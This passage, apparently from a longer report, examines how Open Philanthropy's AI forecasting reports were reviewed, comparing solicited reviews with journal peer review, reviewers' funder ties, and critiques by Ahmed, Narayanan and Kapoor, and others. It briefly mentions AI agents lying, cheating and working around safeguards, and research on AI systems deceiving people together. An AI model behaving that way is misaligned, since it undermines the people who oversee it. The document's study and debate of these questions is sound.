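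Journals can force authors to respond, but it is hard to show that this changes the text much. Carneiro and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in the biomedical literature*, used a checklist to measure how completely papers described their methods and results. The published versions covered about 5 percentage points more of the checklist than their preprints. The checklist doesn't measure whether the conclusions are right, so this may understate what referees contribute.

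The evidence on how well journal reviewers catch errors is worse. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues sent about 600 *British Medical Journal* reviewers papers that each contained nine deliberately added major errors. Reviewers found fewer than three on average in the first paper, and training made little difference. They were volunteers checking medical trials, which is much more standard work than reviewing a forecast based on neuroscience and hardware prices.

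Referees might therefore also have missed the flaw that a blog reader found in Cotra's report in 2026, her use of kidneys and solar panels to compare AI algorithms with the brain. But the forecast's worst error was her estimate of algorithmic progress, and she had admitted in the report how little research she had done on it. A referee only had to read that admission and ask for more work. A journal editor could then have refused to publish until she had done it, whereas Open Philanthropy's reviewers could only have suggested it.

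### Publication without a veto

Open Philanthropy came closest to asking outsiders for permission to publish in its questions to Korinek. It told him that Davidson would probably publish some version of the report online unless "game-changing considerations" came up, and asked whether this was the right direction. Korinek said the report would be a useful contribution, "together with some additional generalizations and qualifications". If he had said no, Open Philanthropy would still have made the decision. Its managers could have withheld any of the reports, and outsiders cannot know whether they withheld others.

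The value of journal review to readers depends on how well referees choose papers, and referees often disagree about which ones deserve publication. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering more than 19,000 manuscripts and found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two referees each favour half the papers, they would agree on 50 out of 100 by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on about 58.

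In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of machine learning's main conferences, had two separate committees judge the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed on about 26 per cent of them. Each accepted a little over a fifth of the papers, so random choices would have produced disagreement on about 35 per cent. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) compared reviewers' scores with the papers' later citation counts. The scores predicted citations for the rejected papers but not for the accepted ones, so Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

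Peer review looks better in economics journals. In *What Do Editors Maximize?* (2020), Card and DellaVigna studied nearly 30,000 submissions to four leading journals and found that referees' recommendations strongly predicted later citations. Citations measure influence as well as quality, and publication in a famous journal itself attracts citations, though Card and DellaVigna tried to allow for this.

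So acceptance at a good journal is some evidence that a paper isn't bad, and weaker evidence that it is excellent. Readers of the worldview reports had neither kind of evidence from a journal. Submitting Cotra's report to one would probably have made a visible difference, because few editors would publish a paper whose author warns that her numbers are still changing. Readers would then have waited longer for a framework that many of them found useful, but might have got a better estimate of algorithmic progress with it.

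### Whom the reviews persuaded

If the reviews had worked as a signal, people deciding whether to trust the reports would have looked at them. Yet *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, which looked for faults in the forecasts Karnofsky based on the reports, mentions that Open Philanthropy had published reviews but does not analyse them. It agrees with Karnofsky's reading of the reports and calls his forecasts reasonable.

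A red team reads much more diligently than most readers. The solicited reviews were probably too long for people who wanted reassurance, and there was no quick verdict because nobody had the job of weighing them and deciding what they showed. Readers of a journal article can get a quick verdict from the journal's name alone.

Jennifer Lin's critique of the biological anchors report was judged outside Open Philanthropy. She wrote it in April 2022, and it won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, the movement to find the most effective ways to do good, in which Open Philanthropy has many of its roots. According to the contest judges' summary in *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, Lin gave reasons to doubt that the AI designs of 2022 would scale up to general intelligence, and argued that nobody knows how to specify the set of possible algorithms that Cotra's method has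 to search. Her review appeared in Open Philanthropy's folder that November, but readers of the folder weren't told which reviews were strong.

### The record of disagreement

The reports preserve disagreement much better than journals do. The title page of the version of Carlsmith's report that he posted on a preprint server in 2022 links to the reviews, including those by the superforecasters, so its readers can go straight to people who think he is wrong. Readers of an ordinary journal see only the decision to publish, even though a kappa of 0.17 means that many published papers had a referee who wanted to reject them.

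Other researchers can also learn from reviewers' answers what would settle an argument. Aschenbrenner wrote that he would be most excited by technical research into whether many AI systems could deceive people in the same way at once and whether one could suddenly leap ahead of the rest. He thought the results could substantially change his estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe.

In June 2025 *Nature* began publishing the referee reports for all newly submitted research papers that it accepts. Bravo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals*, examined more than 18,000 reviews and found that publishing them did not noticeably change referees' willingness to review, their speed or their recommendations. Only about 8 per cent of the referees agreed to have their names published, whereas ten of the twelve published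 reviewers of Carlsmith's report signed their reviews.

An economist and four superforecasters kept their reviews of Carlsmith's report private, so the public record is incomplete. Those reviews might be harsher than the published ones, or just less polished.

In solicited review, nobody has to resolve disagreements either. Two readers of *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* disagreed with his way of combining Cotra's anchors but added that they might be missing something. A journal editor would have asked Roodman to respond to them and Cotra to answer Roodman's objection in the text.

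### The reviewers' ties to the funder

Journals expect referees with close ties to an author to decline. Open Philanthropy's summary of the reviews of Carlsmith's report lists the reviewers' probabilities and main objections, but not who employed them. Readers can look up much of this, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants and most of the reviewers have public careers. In the table, a grantee is a group that has received money from Open Philanthropy.

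| Reviewer | Known connection |
|---|---|
| David Roodman | Employee of Open Philanthropy |
| Carl Shulman | Links to Open Philanthropy and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a grantee |
| Ben Garfinkel | Worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, both grantees |
| Philip Trammell, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad | Worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a grantee |
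| Ben Levinstein | Earlier worked at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Nate Soares | Ran MIRI |
| Eli Lifland | Worked at Ought, an AI research group and grantee |
| Robin Hanson | Open Philanthropy gave his university about $277,000 in 2016 for his research on AI scenarios |
| Anton Korinek | Later led work on the economics of AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Joined Beckstead's Future Fund in 2022 |
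| Daniel Kokotajlo | Worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, then at OpenAI |
| Neel Nanda | Later worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl, Jakub Growiec and David Wallace | None apparent from their reviews |
| Carlsmith's two anonymous reviewers and the superforecasters | Unknown |

Such a tie is not necessarily a conflict of interest. Thorstad's salary did not depend on agreeing with Carlsmith, and nothing suggests that anyone thought it did. Some connections also formed after the reviews. Aschenbrenner reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021, apparently at Beckstead's request, and was working for Beckstead within about a year. He then went to OpenAI. Aaronson describes in *Situational Awareness* getting to know him there, on a team that worked on controlling advanced AI. People move between these organisations often enough that a reviewer might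 reasonably see the author's employer as a future employer or funder.

The ties did not produce agreement. Six of the ten named reviewers of Carlsmith's report had worked for a grantee, including Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate, and Soares, who gave the highest. Hanson, whose research Open Philanthropy had funded, wrote one of the sharper criticisms of Davidson's earlier report. An Open Philanthropy newsletter describes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist well known for scepticism about AI risk, as a grantee.

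Ties could still affect which points reviewers disputed. Someone who has spent years at an institute that studies humanity's survival is likely to think it sensible to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe, whatever number they reach. A sceptic from elsewhere might reject the whole exercise, and would be less likely to be invited or to accept. The reviews of Davidson's growth report are weak evidence for this. Jones and Vollrath, who had no apparent ties to the funder, thought explosive growth very unlikely, but Gaggl, who also had none, thought a period of it plausible.

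### Scholars who feared losing money

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then early-career researchers in the effective altruism community, published a paper criticising the methods of research on existential risk. They focused on what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered dominant in the field. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described what happened before they published the paper.

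"Democratising Risk", by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom the pair chose because they expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers argued respectfully and improved the paper. Others accused the pair of bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending important funders. Cremer reported that senior scholars had privately told her and Kemp that criticising central figures could cost people funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." She also thought reviewers had demanded far more proof from the paper than the field demanded of orthodox ideas.

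Funders answered quickly. Beckstead replied that such criticism would not count as a "black mark" against the authors or their institutions in any funding decision he made. Another reply welcomed the paper and said whoever had warned them "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to help pay for criticism of the movement's ideas, and so did the manager of a group of grantmaking funds.

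Other commenters were less sympathetic. One called the paper poorly argued, asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined", and thought funders should eventually drop researchers who keep making bad arguments. Someone replied that a funder that judges quality case by case may end up rewarding people for reaching its own conclusions.

Cremer's account of the funders is second-hand, and she gives no example of Open Philanthropy punishing a critic. But the funders' assurances do not remove the problem, because a scholar who stays silent out of fear leaves no evidence of it. Unsuccessful applicants may also not know why they were rejected. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser complained of a growing number of misconceptions about which AI work Open Philanthropy funds and why. If people in the community often guess wrong about this, some rejected applicants may well assume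 they were turned down for something they said.

A journal referee is anonymous to the author and usually has nothing to gain from the publisher. Open Philanthropy's reviewers could be anonymous to the public but not to Open Philanthropy, which received their forms and might later decide on their grant applications. Sending reviews through an intermediary, as the superforecasters did, protects reviewers better.

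Some people who thought AI was more urgent than Open Philanthropy did had a similar complaint about the funder's power. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post on LessWrong, charges that "invalidly arrived-at beliefs" about AI timelines controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy promoted them at the expense of saner ones. The post uses Cotra's report as its main example and invites readers to prove its argument wrong. It objects that the money followed the wrong approach, whereas Cremer and Kemp want many more approaches to the subject. Both complaints depend on Open Philanthropy having funded so much of the field.

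### Three other ways to review a report

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, produce long reports on questions that cross disciplines, often for an agency that funds them. A committee of volunteer experts writes the report, and outside experts review the draft without the committee knowing who they are. The committee must respond to their comments, and an independent overseer must approve the responses before the report goes to the sponsor or the public. The published report names the reviewers but explains that they did not endorse its conclusions or see the final text. Passing this review is a strong sign of quality, but the comments stay confidential, so readers can't see what the reviewers disagreed with.

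Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on the capabilities and risks of AI for governments. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The panel comments on drafts but has no veto, and the writers control the content. The panel is independent because it has many nominators, so no single funder picks it. The report has to cover its contributors' views in one text. On the chance of people losing control of AI, the 2025 edition reports that some experts find this implausible, some think it likely, and others think it unlikely but worth attention because it would be so severe. Carlsmith's table, by contrast, shows who holds each view and where in the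 argument they disagree.

The Unjournal, a non-profit founded by the economist David Reinstein, reviews research without publishing it. Its managers choose papers that are already online, mostly in economics and related fields, and pay specialists several hundred dollars each to evaluate them. Evaluators can sign or stay anonymous. The Unjournal publishes their evaluations with numerical ratings, ranges that show how sure they are, and any reply from the authors, who can still submit the paper to a journal. This is close to what Open Philanthropy did with Carlsmith's report, except that the people who commission the review neither wrote nor funded the paper. Open Philanthropy could have arranged this at little cost, but the review would not have been entirely independent, because much of The Unjournal's early money came from funders close to effective altruism.

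### Going outside the journals

A funder that needs to make grants this year can't wait for journal referees. Carlsmith finished his report in April 2021, but the academic chapter based on it came out in 2025, long after he had doubled his estimate of the risk. Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster than evidence about most subjects. A randomised trial by METR, the AI testing group, found that the AI tools of early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. According to Cotra, when her colleagues tried to test the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI.

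Length is another difficulty, because most journals would not print Cotra's 169 pages or Davidson's main report with all its appendices. An author could cut a report down to an article, but would first remove parts that give the worldview reports much of their value, such as weights for competing estimates and admissions of weak evidence.

Journals also have trouble reviewing work that spans several disciplines. An economics editor could easily have found referees for Davidson's growth models, but hardly any of the usual referees could have judged his heavy reliance on Cotra's biological anchors, which depend on neuroscience and the price of computer chips. Open Philanthropy recruited a philosopher, a forecaster and an AI safety researcher to review a single report.

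All three arguments are better reasons for publishing a report before journal review than for never submitting any of it. Economists routinely post a working paper, argue about it for a year or two, and then send it to a journal. Davidson's work on growth models could have gone to an economics journal while the full report stayed online, and Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation could have gone to a neuroscience journal. The contest winners who wrote about interest rates turned their essay into an academic paper. Open Philanthropy's analysts may have had better uses for their time, since they were writing for a grantmaker with other questions waiting. That is a sensible choice for an employer, but it meant that the reports missed the scrutiny of journal review.

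Cremer's post gives another reason to want that test. She thought the field had adopted some ideas wholesale with almost no peer-reviewed research behind them. Her example was differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If a few respected people recommend an idea and no outsider has a professional reason to attack it, the idea can become widely accepted without anyone having checked it.

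Journals give academics more reason to argue a case thoroughly, because they get credit for a paper and almost none for filling in a funder's form. David Thorstad, who had unsuccessfully asked for outside judges in the essay contest, criticised Carlsmith's report in both formats. His solicited review did little to justify its very low figures, while his 2026 paper argued the case at length. But the paper came five years after the report.

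Cotra has come to defend science's slow procedures, with qualifications. In a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she compares science to a court, which makes a jury ignore rumours about the defendant even though rumours are sometimes good evidence. Individuals can get to the truth sooner by using everything they know. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, and scientists took roughly another eighty years to reach anything like a consensus. But people have biases and conflicts of interest, and outsiders can check whether a researcher followed rules such as preregistration and peer review much more easily than whether the researcher is honest.

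For this reason she has some sympathy with Narayanan and his co-author, who argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. She strongly disagrees with them about the danger, but she expects that if governments stopped insisting on scientific evidence, they would be much more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful AI laws.

Cotra also thinks these norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI is changing faster than scientists can build a solid understanding of it. She does not expect the evidence about AI risk to become as strong as the evidence that tobacco causes lung cancer. She hopes for a narrower consensus that could support technical standards, since researchers can now test AI systems directly. They have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards, whereas ten or fifteen years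 ago they had only arguments.

Her distinction between speculative and established claims suggests different standards for different users. Open Philanthropy was deciding how to spend a donor's money, and a donor can reasonably act on a speculative argument if the stakes are high and nobody has a better estimate. Solicited reviews are enough for that, provided the donor reads them and is willing to change its mind. A government that wants to restrict an industry has to justify the restriction to people who never agreed to act on speculation, and a report written by the funder's staff and reviewed by people the funder chose gives them little reason to accept it.

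## How people outside the AI safety community received the reports

Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith got most of their detailed criticism from people Open Philanthropy had invited or who already read the same forums. Outsiders tended to encounter the AI safety community before any of its reports, and much of what they wrote was about the community.

### A study of how the community forms its beliefs

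In April 2024 Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. They had worked on the paper at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and her co-authors wanted to know which habits hold together the people who fear that AI could end or ruin human life.

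Ahmed described the team's method in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. They began in 2022 with the grants of the FTX-financed Future Fund, which they used to find out who was doing AI safety work. They then looked at what these people had studied, mostly computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics and physics, with some philosophy, and at the books they had in common, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. The paper describes only this community and leaves aside AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies harms AI already does, such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests after a false face match.

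An abstract from Princeton CITP lists the four sites that the team studied:

1. Web forums and career advice
2. AI forecasting
3. AI safety research papers
4. Prize competitions

Ahmed and her co-authors argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other at these sites. They open the paper with an imaginary student who joins a campus reading group, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings.

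Someone could find one of the worldview reports, Cotra's forecast, on LessWrong, take an introductory course that linked to it, enter Open Philanthropy's contest on the same question, and then apply to Open Philanthropy for a grant.

Ahmed told Overthink that people in the community post research on web forums where it is "not peer reviewed", and that a sense of urgency leads them to build on one another's work very quickly. This criticism is only partly fair to the worldview reports, since outside experts did review them. But Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith all relied on earlier reports in the series, and although each report had its own reviewers, none of them was responsible for checking the series as a whole.

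The study is limited as a criticism of the reports. Medical students also learn from a canon of books and get career advice from people who share their beliefs, and this doesn't make the beliefs false. Ahmed and her co-authors say only that one has to understand the culture to evaluate its claims. That is a good reason to examine Cotra's forecast more closely, but understanding the culture doesn't replace that examination, and her main mistake was eventually found through an analysis of hardware and algorithm trends.

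### Replies from researchers and lawyers

Kevin Frazier, a law professor who directs the Center for Law and AI Risk, disputed the charge of insularity in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024). He pointed out that the community has members in many countries, professions and disciplines, including people who build AI and would lose money if governments regulated it heavily. He thought this made the community hard to dismiss as a clique.

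It is a weak answer to Ahmed, whose claim was about shared practices. A Japanese lawyer and a Californian engineer can read the same forum and defer to the same forecast. Better evidence comes from a group of doctoral students in social science, who mapped who writes papers with whom. In *What holds AI safety together?* they used 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that universities were the most central institutions, while the leading AI companies kept surprisingly to themselves. A small group of researchers with several affiliations each held the network together. The students compared the field to a trading zone, where institutions of different kinds exchange knowledge and money. (They posted the dataset and asked readers to check it, so these results are provisional.)

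Co-authorship shows that the community is connected to universities, but not whether anyone checks its work. On that question, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University mostly agrees with the critics. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers for five practices. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue acceptable goals.

| Practice | Papers with it, out of ten | 95% confidence interval |
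|---|---|---|
| Reporting worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification | 0 | 0–28% |
| Explicit discussion of limitations | 9 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |

Navaie counted a paper as independently verified if it cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He set a low bar for limitations, counting any substantial section on them. His sample of ten papers is very small, and he coded them alone. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

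Even so, the worldview reports followed a similar pattern. They were frank about their weak points but were not independently verified. The solicited reviews would probably not have met Navaie's standard, because the reviewers judged the argument without checking its trends against fresh data. John Crox made that kind of check on Cotra's forecast years later.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring system that journals, funders and laboratories could apply. The code would make safety claims easier for independent people to inspect, but he says it wouldn't certify any AI system as safe.

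### The case against using the probabilities in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, criticized the probability estimates themselves. In July 2024 they published the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, now called AI as a Normal Technology. They do not mention Cotra's, Davidson's or Carlsmith's reports by name. Their main example is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind.

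Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that wants to ban the open release of AI models, for instance, must explain the ban to the companies and users who would lose by it. If the explanation relies on a probability, someone has to be able to say where the probability came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor know of three possible sources.

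An estimate of AI risk might be based on past cases. Insurers predict car accidents this way, and their results differ by perhaps 20 per cent depending on which drivers they compare. For AI catastrophe, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can learn nothing from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

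A probability can also come from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would darken the sky. Narayanan and Kapoor say the closest equivalent in AI is the attempt to use the brain's computation to predict how much human-level AI needs. They find its assumptions far more tenuous than the astronomers' and add that it doesn't address loss of control. This is a fair description of the biological anchors, and both points are correct, though Cotra never claimed to estimate the risk of losing control.

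That leaves only judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent, while the middle half of the superforecasters ranged from almost zero to 1 per cent. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations, they found the sort of speculation that anyone might produce. Carlsmith's twelve reviewers are a more dramatic example of the same problem, since their answers differed by a factor of almost four million.

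Narayanan and Kapoor complain that a subjective probability lets the forecaster avoid giving reasons. Carlsmith, however, gave reasons for each of his six premises, so a reader can see which ones matter most to his conclusion. Those reasons help a reader judge whether a probability should be higher or lower, but Carlsmith could not give a basis for putting disempowerment at 40 per cent rather than 10 or 80.

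### Whether a track record could help

People often trust forecasters who cannot explain themselves if they have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor think that past accuracy is not a good reason for trust when the forecasts are about rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of any event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for there to be a 95 per cent chance that the better forecaster scores higher. They conclude that exaggeration of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

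That goes too far. The number is so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 questions are enough. If all the questions concern events with true chances spread evenly between 0 and 1 per cent, about 1,000 are enough. A patient organisation could collect that many questions about floods, coups and bankruptcies, but not about AI catastrophes. The conclusion therefore holds for the essay's subject, though mostly for the essay's first reason, that nothing similar has happened before.

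They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also encourage higher estimates, because a forecaster who says zero and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, while one who says 1 per cent about something that never happens loses almost nothing. Carlsmith had admitted that his worried colleagues probably biased him in a similar way.

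Narayanan and Kapoor object to using estimates of AI risk to justify laws. They have no objection to forecasting as an academic activity, and they accept that it may help companies and other private decision-makers, which would include a philanthropic funder choosing its grants.

### Replies, and where the argument stands

In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of catastrophe. If nobody can estimate the risk, he asked, how can anyone be confident that restrictions would raise it? He agreed with their advice that governments prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also be good on balance if the risk is high.

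This is the strongest reply because it accepts their premises. They had partly answered it in a footnote, saying that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That would explain why a government should not act on a guess of 10 per cent, but it doesn't support their own prediction about what restrictions would cause, which also needs evidence.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, makes a more practical case for probabilities. It argues that they let people track who has been right about AI progress and can be used with other tools such as scenario planning. Tracking accuracy this way works well for AI progress, where questions resolve every year. Narayanan and Kapoor had already endorsed that kind of forecasting, so the two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests.

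Another reader of AI as a Normal Technology raised a problem that neither side had addressed. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that engineers would deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but someone would still need to build the rocket. To decide what to do, a government needs to know how much its action would change the risk. Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate already includes his expectation that companies and governments will react to smaller accidents, so it doesn't show what would happen if they didn't.

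In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who relied on such estimates to prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts. The two groups have since proved about equally accurate on the tournament's resolved questions, which removes most of the reason for that preference. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that little evidence could emerge that would change anyone's mind about catastrophic risk. The recorded cases of AI agents lying and cheating don't establish a probability of catastrophe, but they are the kind of evidence that the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had asked for.

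The main disagreement is now about the burden of proof. Cotra, who thinks the danger is great, has conceded that governments should be slow to act on speculation. Navaie agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that alignment research lacks the base rates that would make a numerical safety threshold meaningful, but draws the opposite lesson. Because a catastrophe might be irreversible, he wants people to treat every claim that a system is safe as false until it survives severe tests. Aircraft makers already work under a similar rule, but regulators imposed it on an industry whose crashes everybody could see. A government that wants to impose it on AI first has to persuade people that the comparison holds.

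### One project or several?

Critics from AI ethics make a broader charge about money. For *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed; Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who had edited the special issue; and Émile Torres, who had spent ten years in the movement before turning against it. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Torres argued that profit explains at most half of why companies are racing to build human-level AI, and that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of these ideologies. According to Metcalf, wealthy people have built a funnel that draws scientists and policy staff into the same ideology. He estimated that allied non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress.

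On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether Open Philanthropy's reviewers were independent, because the funder, the analysts, the reviewers and some of the companies belong to one project. Much of the record fits this view. Open Philanthropy set the questions, employed the authors, picked the reviewers and judged the essays, and it had also given money to OpenAI.

Other evidence fits poorly with the idea that Open Philanthropy only wanted to protect a doctrine. It published a superforecaster estimate far below its own analyst's, gave all six contest prizes to essays that offered no reason to worry more, and made a grant to Narayanan himself. Critics could answer that a rich funder can easily tolerate dissent that has no consequences for it, and no published review is known to have changed a grant. But Open Philanthropy could have protected a doctrine more easily without doing these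 things.

*AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, a later podcast, describes the community as propped up by urgency that it reproduces itself. If that fully explained the community's forecasts, they should have predicted faster AI progress than occurred, but Cotra's predicted much slower progress. This urgency may still have inflated the estimates of catastrophe, which events have not tested.

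The critics have a stronger case about values and about which questions get asked. Metcalf objected to a way of thinking in which any future short of utopia counts as a dystopia. Carlsmith's last premise, that humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, comes close to this, and the superforecasters gave it less than half the probability he did. A reader who doesn't share Carlsmith's values can lower his estimate substantially at that step without disputing any facts about AI.

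Burrell would rather see engineers apply AI to one problem at a time, because a system that only diagnoses disease is much easier to understand and control than one meant to answer every question. Carlsmith had considered this possibility under his second premise, but he was forecasting what companies would want to build, while Burrell was recommending what society should choose. Estimating how likely something is can easily leave readers thinking that nobody gets to decide. Ahmed seems to have had something like this in mind for a talk announced by UC Santa Cruz (2025) on how speculation about artificial general intelligence went from a niche thought experiment to something policymakers treat as inevitable.

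Some critics want to change the field's agenda without ending it. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson called its prevailing technical programme inadequate. Lazar later helped organise a workshop where Ahmed presented her study to researchers from both camps. In the account Stanford University published, he concluded that people can set goals such as "safety" only by combining deep technical work with an understanding of incentives and power.

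Burrell told Hendrix that several papers in the special issue, including hers, had not been accepted elsewhere. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had discouraged authors from naming power or sounding negative about the computing community. The editors therefore set up what he called a supportive process, in which the authors reviewed one another. These critics thus reviewed their own work much as the AI safety community does, and for a similar reason, since established venues did not suit their questions, though they did submit the results to a journal.

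### Journalists on the missing peer review

In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the online publication Transformer asked people in the field why they avoid peer review. The article disclosed that Transformer's primary funder is Coefficient Giving, which had recently changed its name from Open Philanthropy.

Most of the answers were about speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research and had written a critique of Cotra's report, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said someone who expects human-level AI within two years might see writing papers as standing around. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, said that by the time a big paper reaches a conference, most people have seen it on Twitter.

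Researchers outside universities had given David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, less flattering reasons. They said that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were busy with other things and nobody wanted to write the papers. Krueger had also warned that some established academics look at LessWrong's more confident claims and conclude that its users know too little to recognize their own ignorance.

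Speed is a good reason to skip journal review for a team testing this month's model, whose results will be out of date by the time a referee reads them. It is a weaker reason for the worldview reports, since Cotra spent more than a year on hers and Carlsmith was asking about 2070. Krueger's first reason may be a better explanation, because the reports were written mainly for an employer and didn't need a journal to reach it.

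The article also cites scientists who compare work on AI scheming with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when enthusiasts read too much into what their animals did. The scientists worry that a small, overlapping group of authors who expect powerful AI soon will over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour in the same way. They want stricter standards because they take the risk seriously.

Transformer concludes that in avoiding academia's delays, the field also gave up the legitimacy it could have inherited from academia. As evidence of that legitimacy, it cites a survey in which the vast majority of American adults trusted scientists to act in the public interest. The article covers Open Philanthropy's grants, which total more than $205 million for work on transformative AI since January 2024, but does not mention the worldview reports or the outside reviews that Open Philanthropy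 had published. Those reviews were an attempt to address the problem the article describes, and they would have been an obvious test of whether something other than a journal can earn trust.

### Who cites the reports, and for what

The outsiders who engaged most closely with the arguments were economists and philosophers, including Benjamin Jones, who wrote about bottlenecks, and David Thorstad, who wrote about instrumental convergence. Both started as invited reviewers, and Thorstad later published his own criticism of Carlsmith's arguments. Open Philanthropy's reviews may have done little to reassure the public, but they got some capable sceptics to read several hundred pages they might otherwise have ignored.

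A second group uses the reports as sources. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns readers that most of the forecasting literature is on blogs, forums and prediction sites, outside indexed academic journals. It uses that literature anyway, on the grounds that Cotra's biological anchors and Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff speeds are highly influential and that the people who write such work are among the deepest thinkers on the subject. It does not mention the published reviews in this justification, although they could have helped defend the use of sources from outside the journals. It relies instead on the writers' reputation, which Open Philanthropy's norm of reasoning transparency was meant to make unnecessary.

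Academic authors also cite Carlsmith. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper about how to define the field, lists both his power-seeking report and the First Monday study in its references. A reference doesn't show whether its authors accept his estimate, and academics probably cite the report mainly because it sets out the argument clearly.

The clearest rejections of such reports come from Narayanan and Kapoor, who would keep the reports' numbers out of lawmaking, and from Torres and Metcalf, who distrust the project behind the reports. None of them needed to examine a particular report to make their case. This is reasonable up to a point, since someone who thinks no method can yield a probability of AI catastrophe has no need to check the six probabilities in Carlsmith's report. But the objection applies equally to careful and careless reports.

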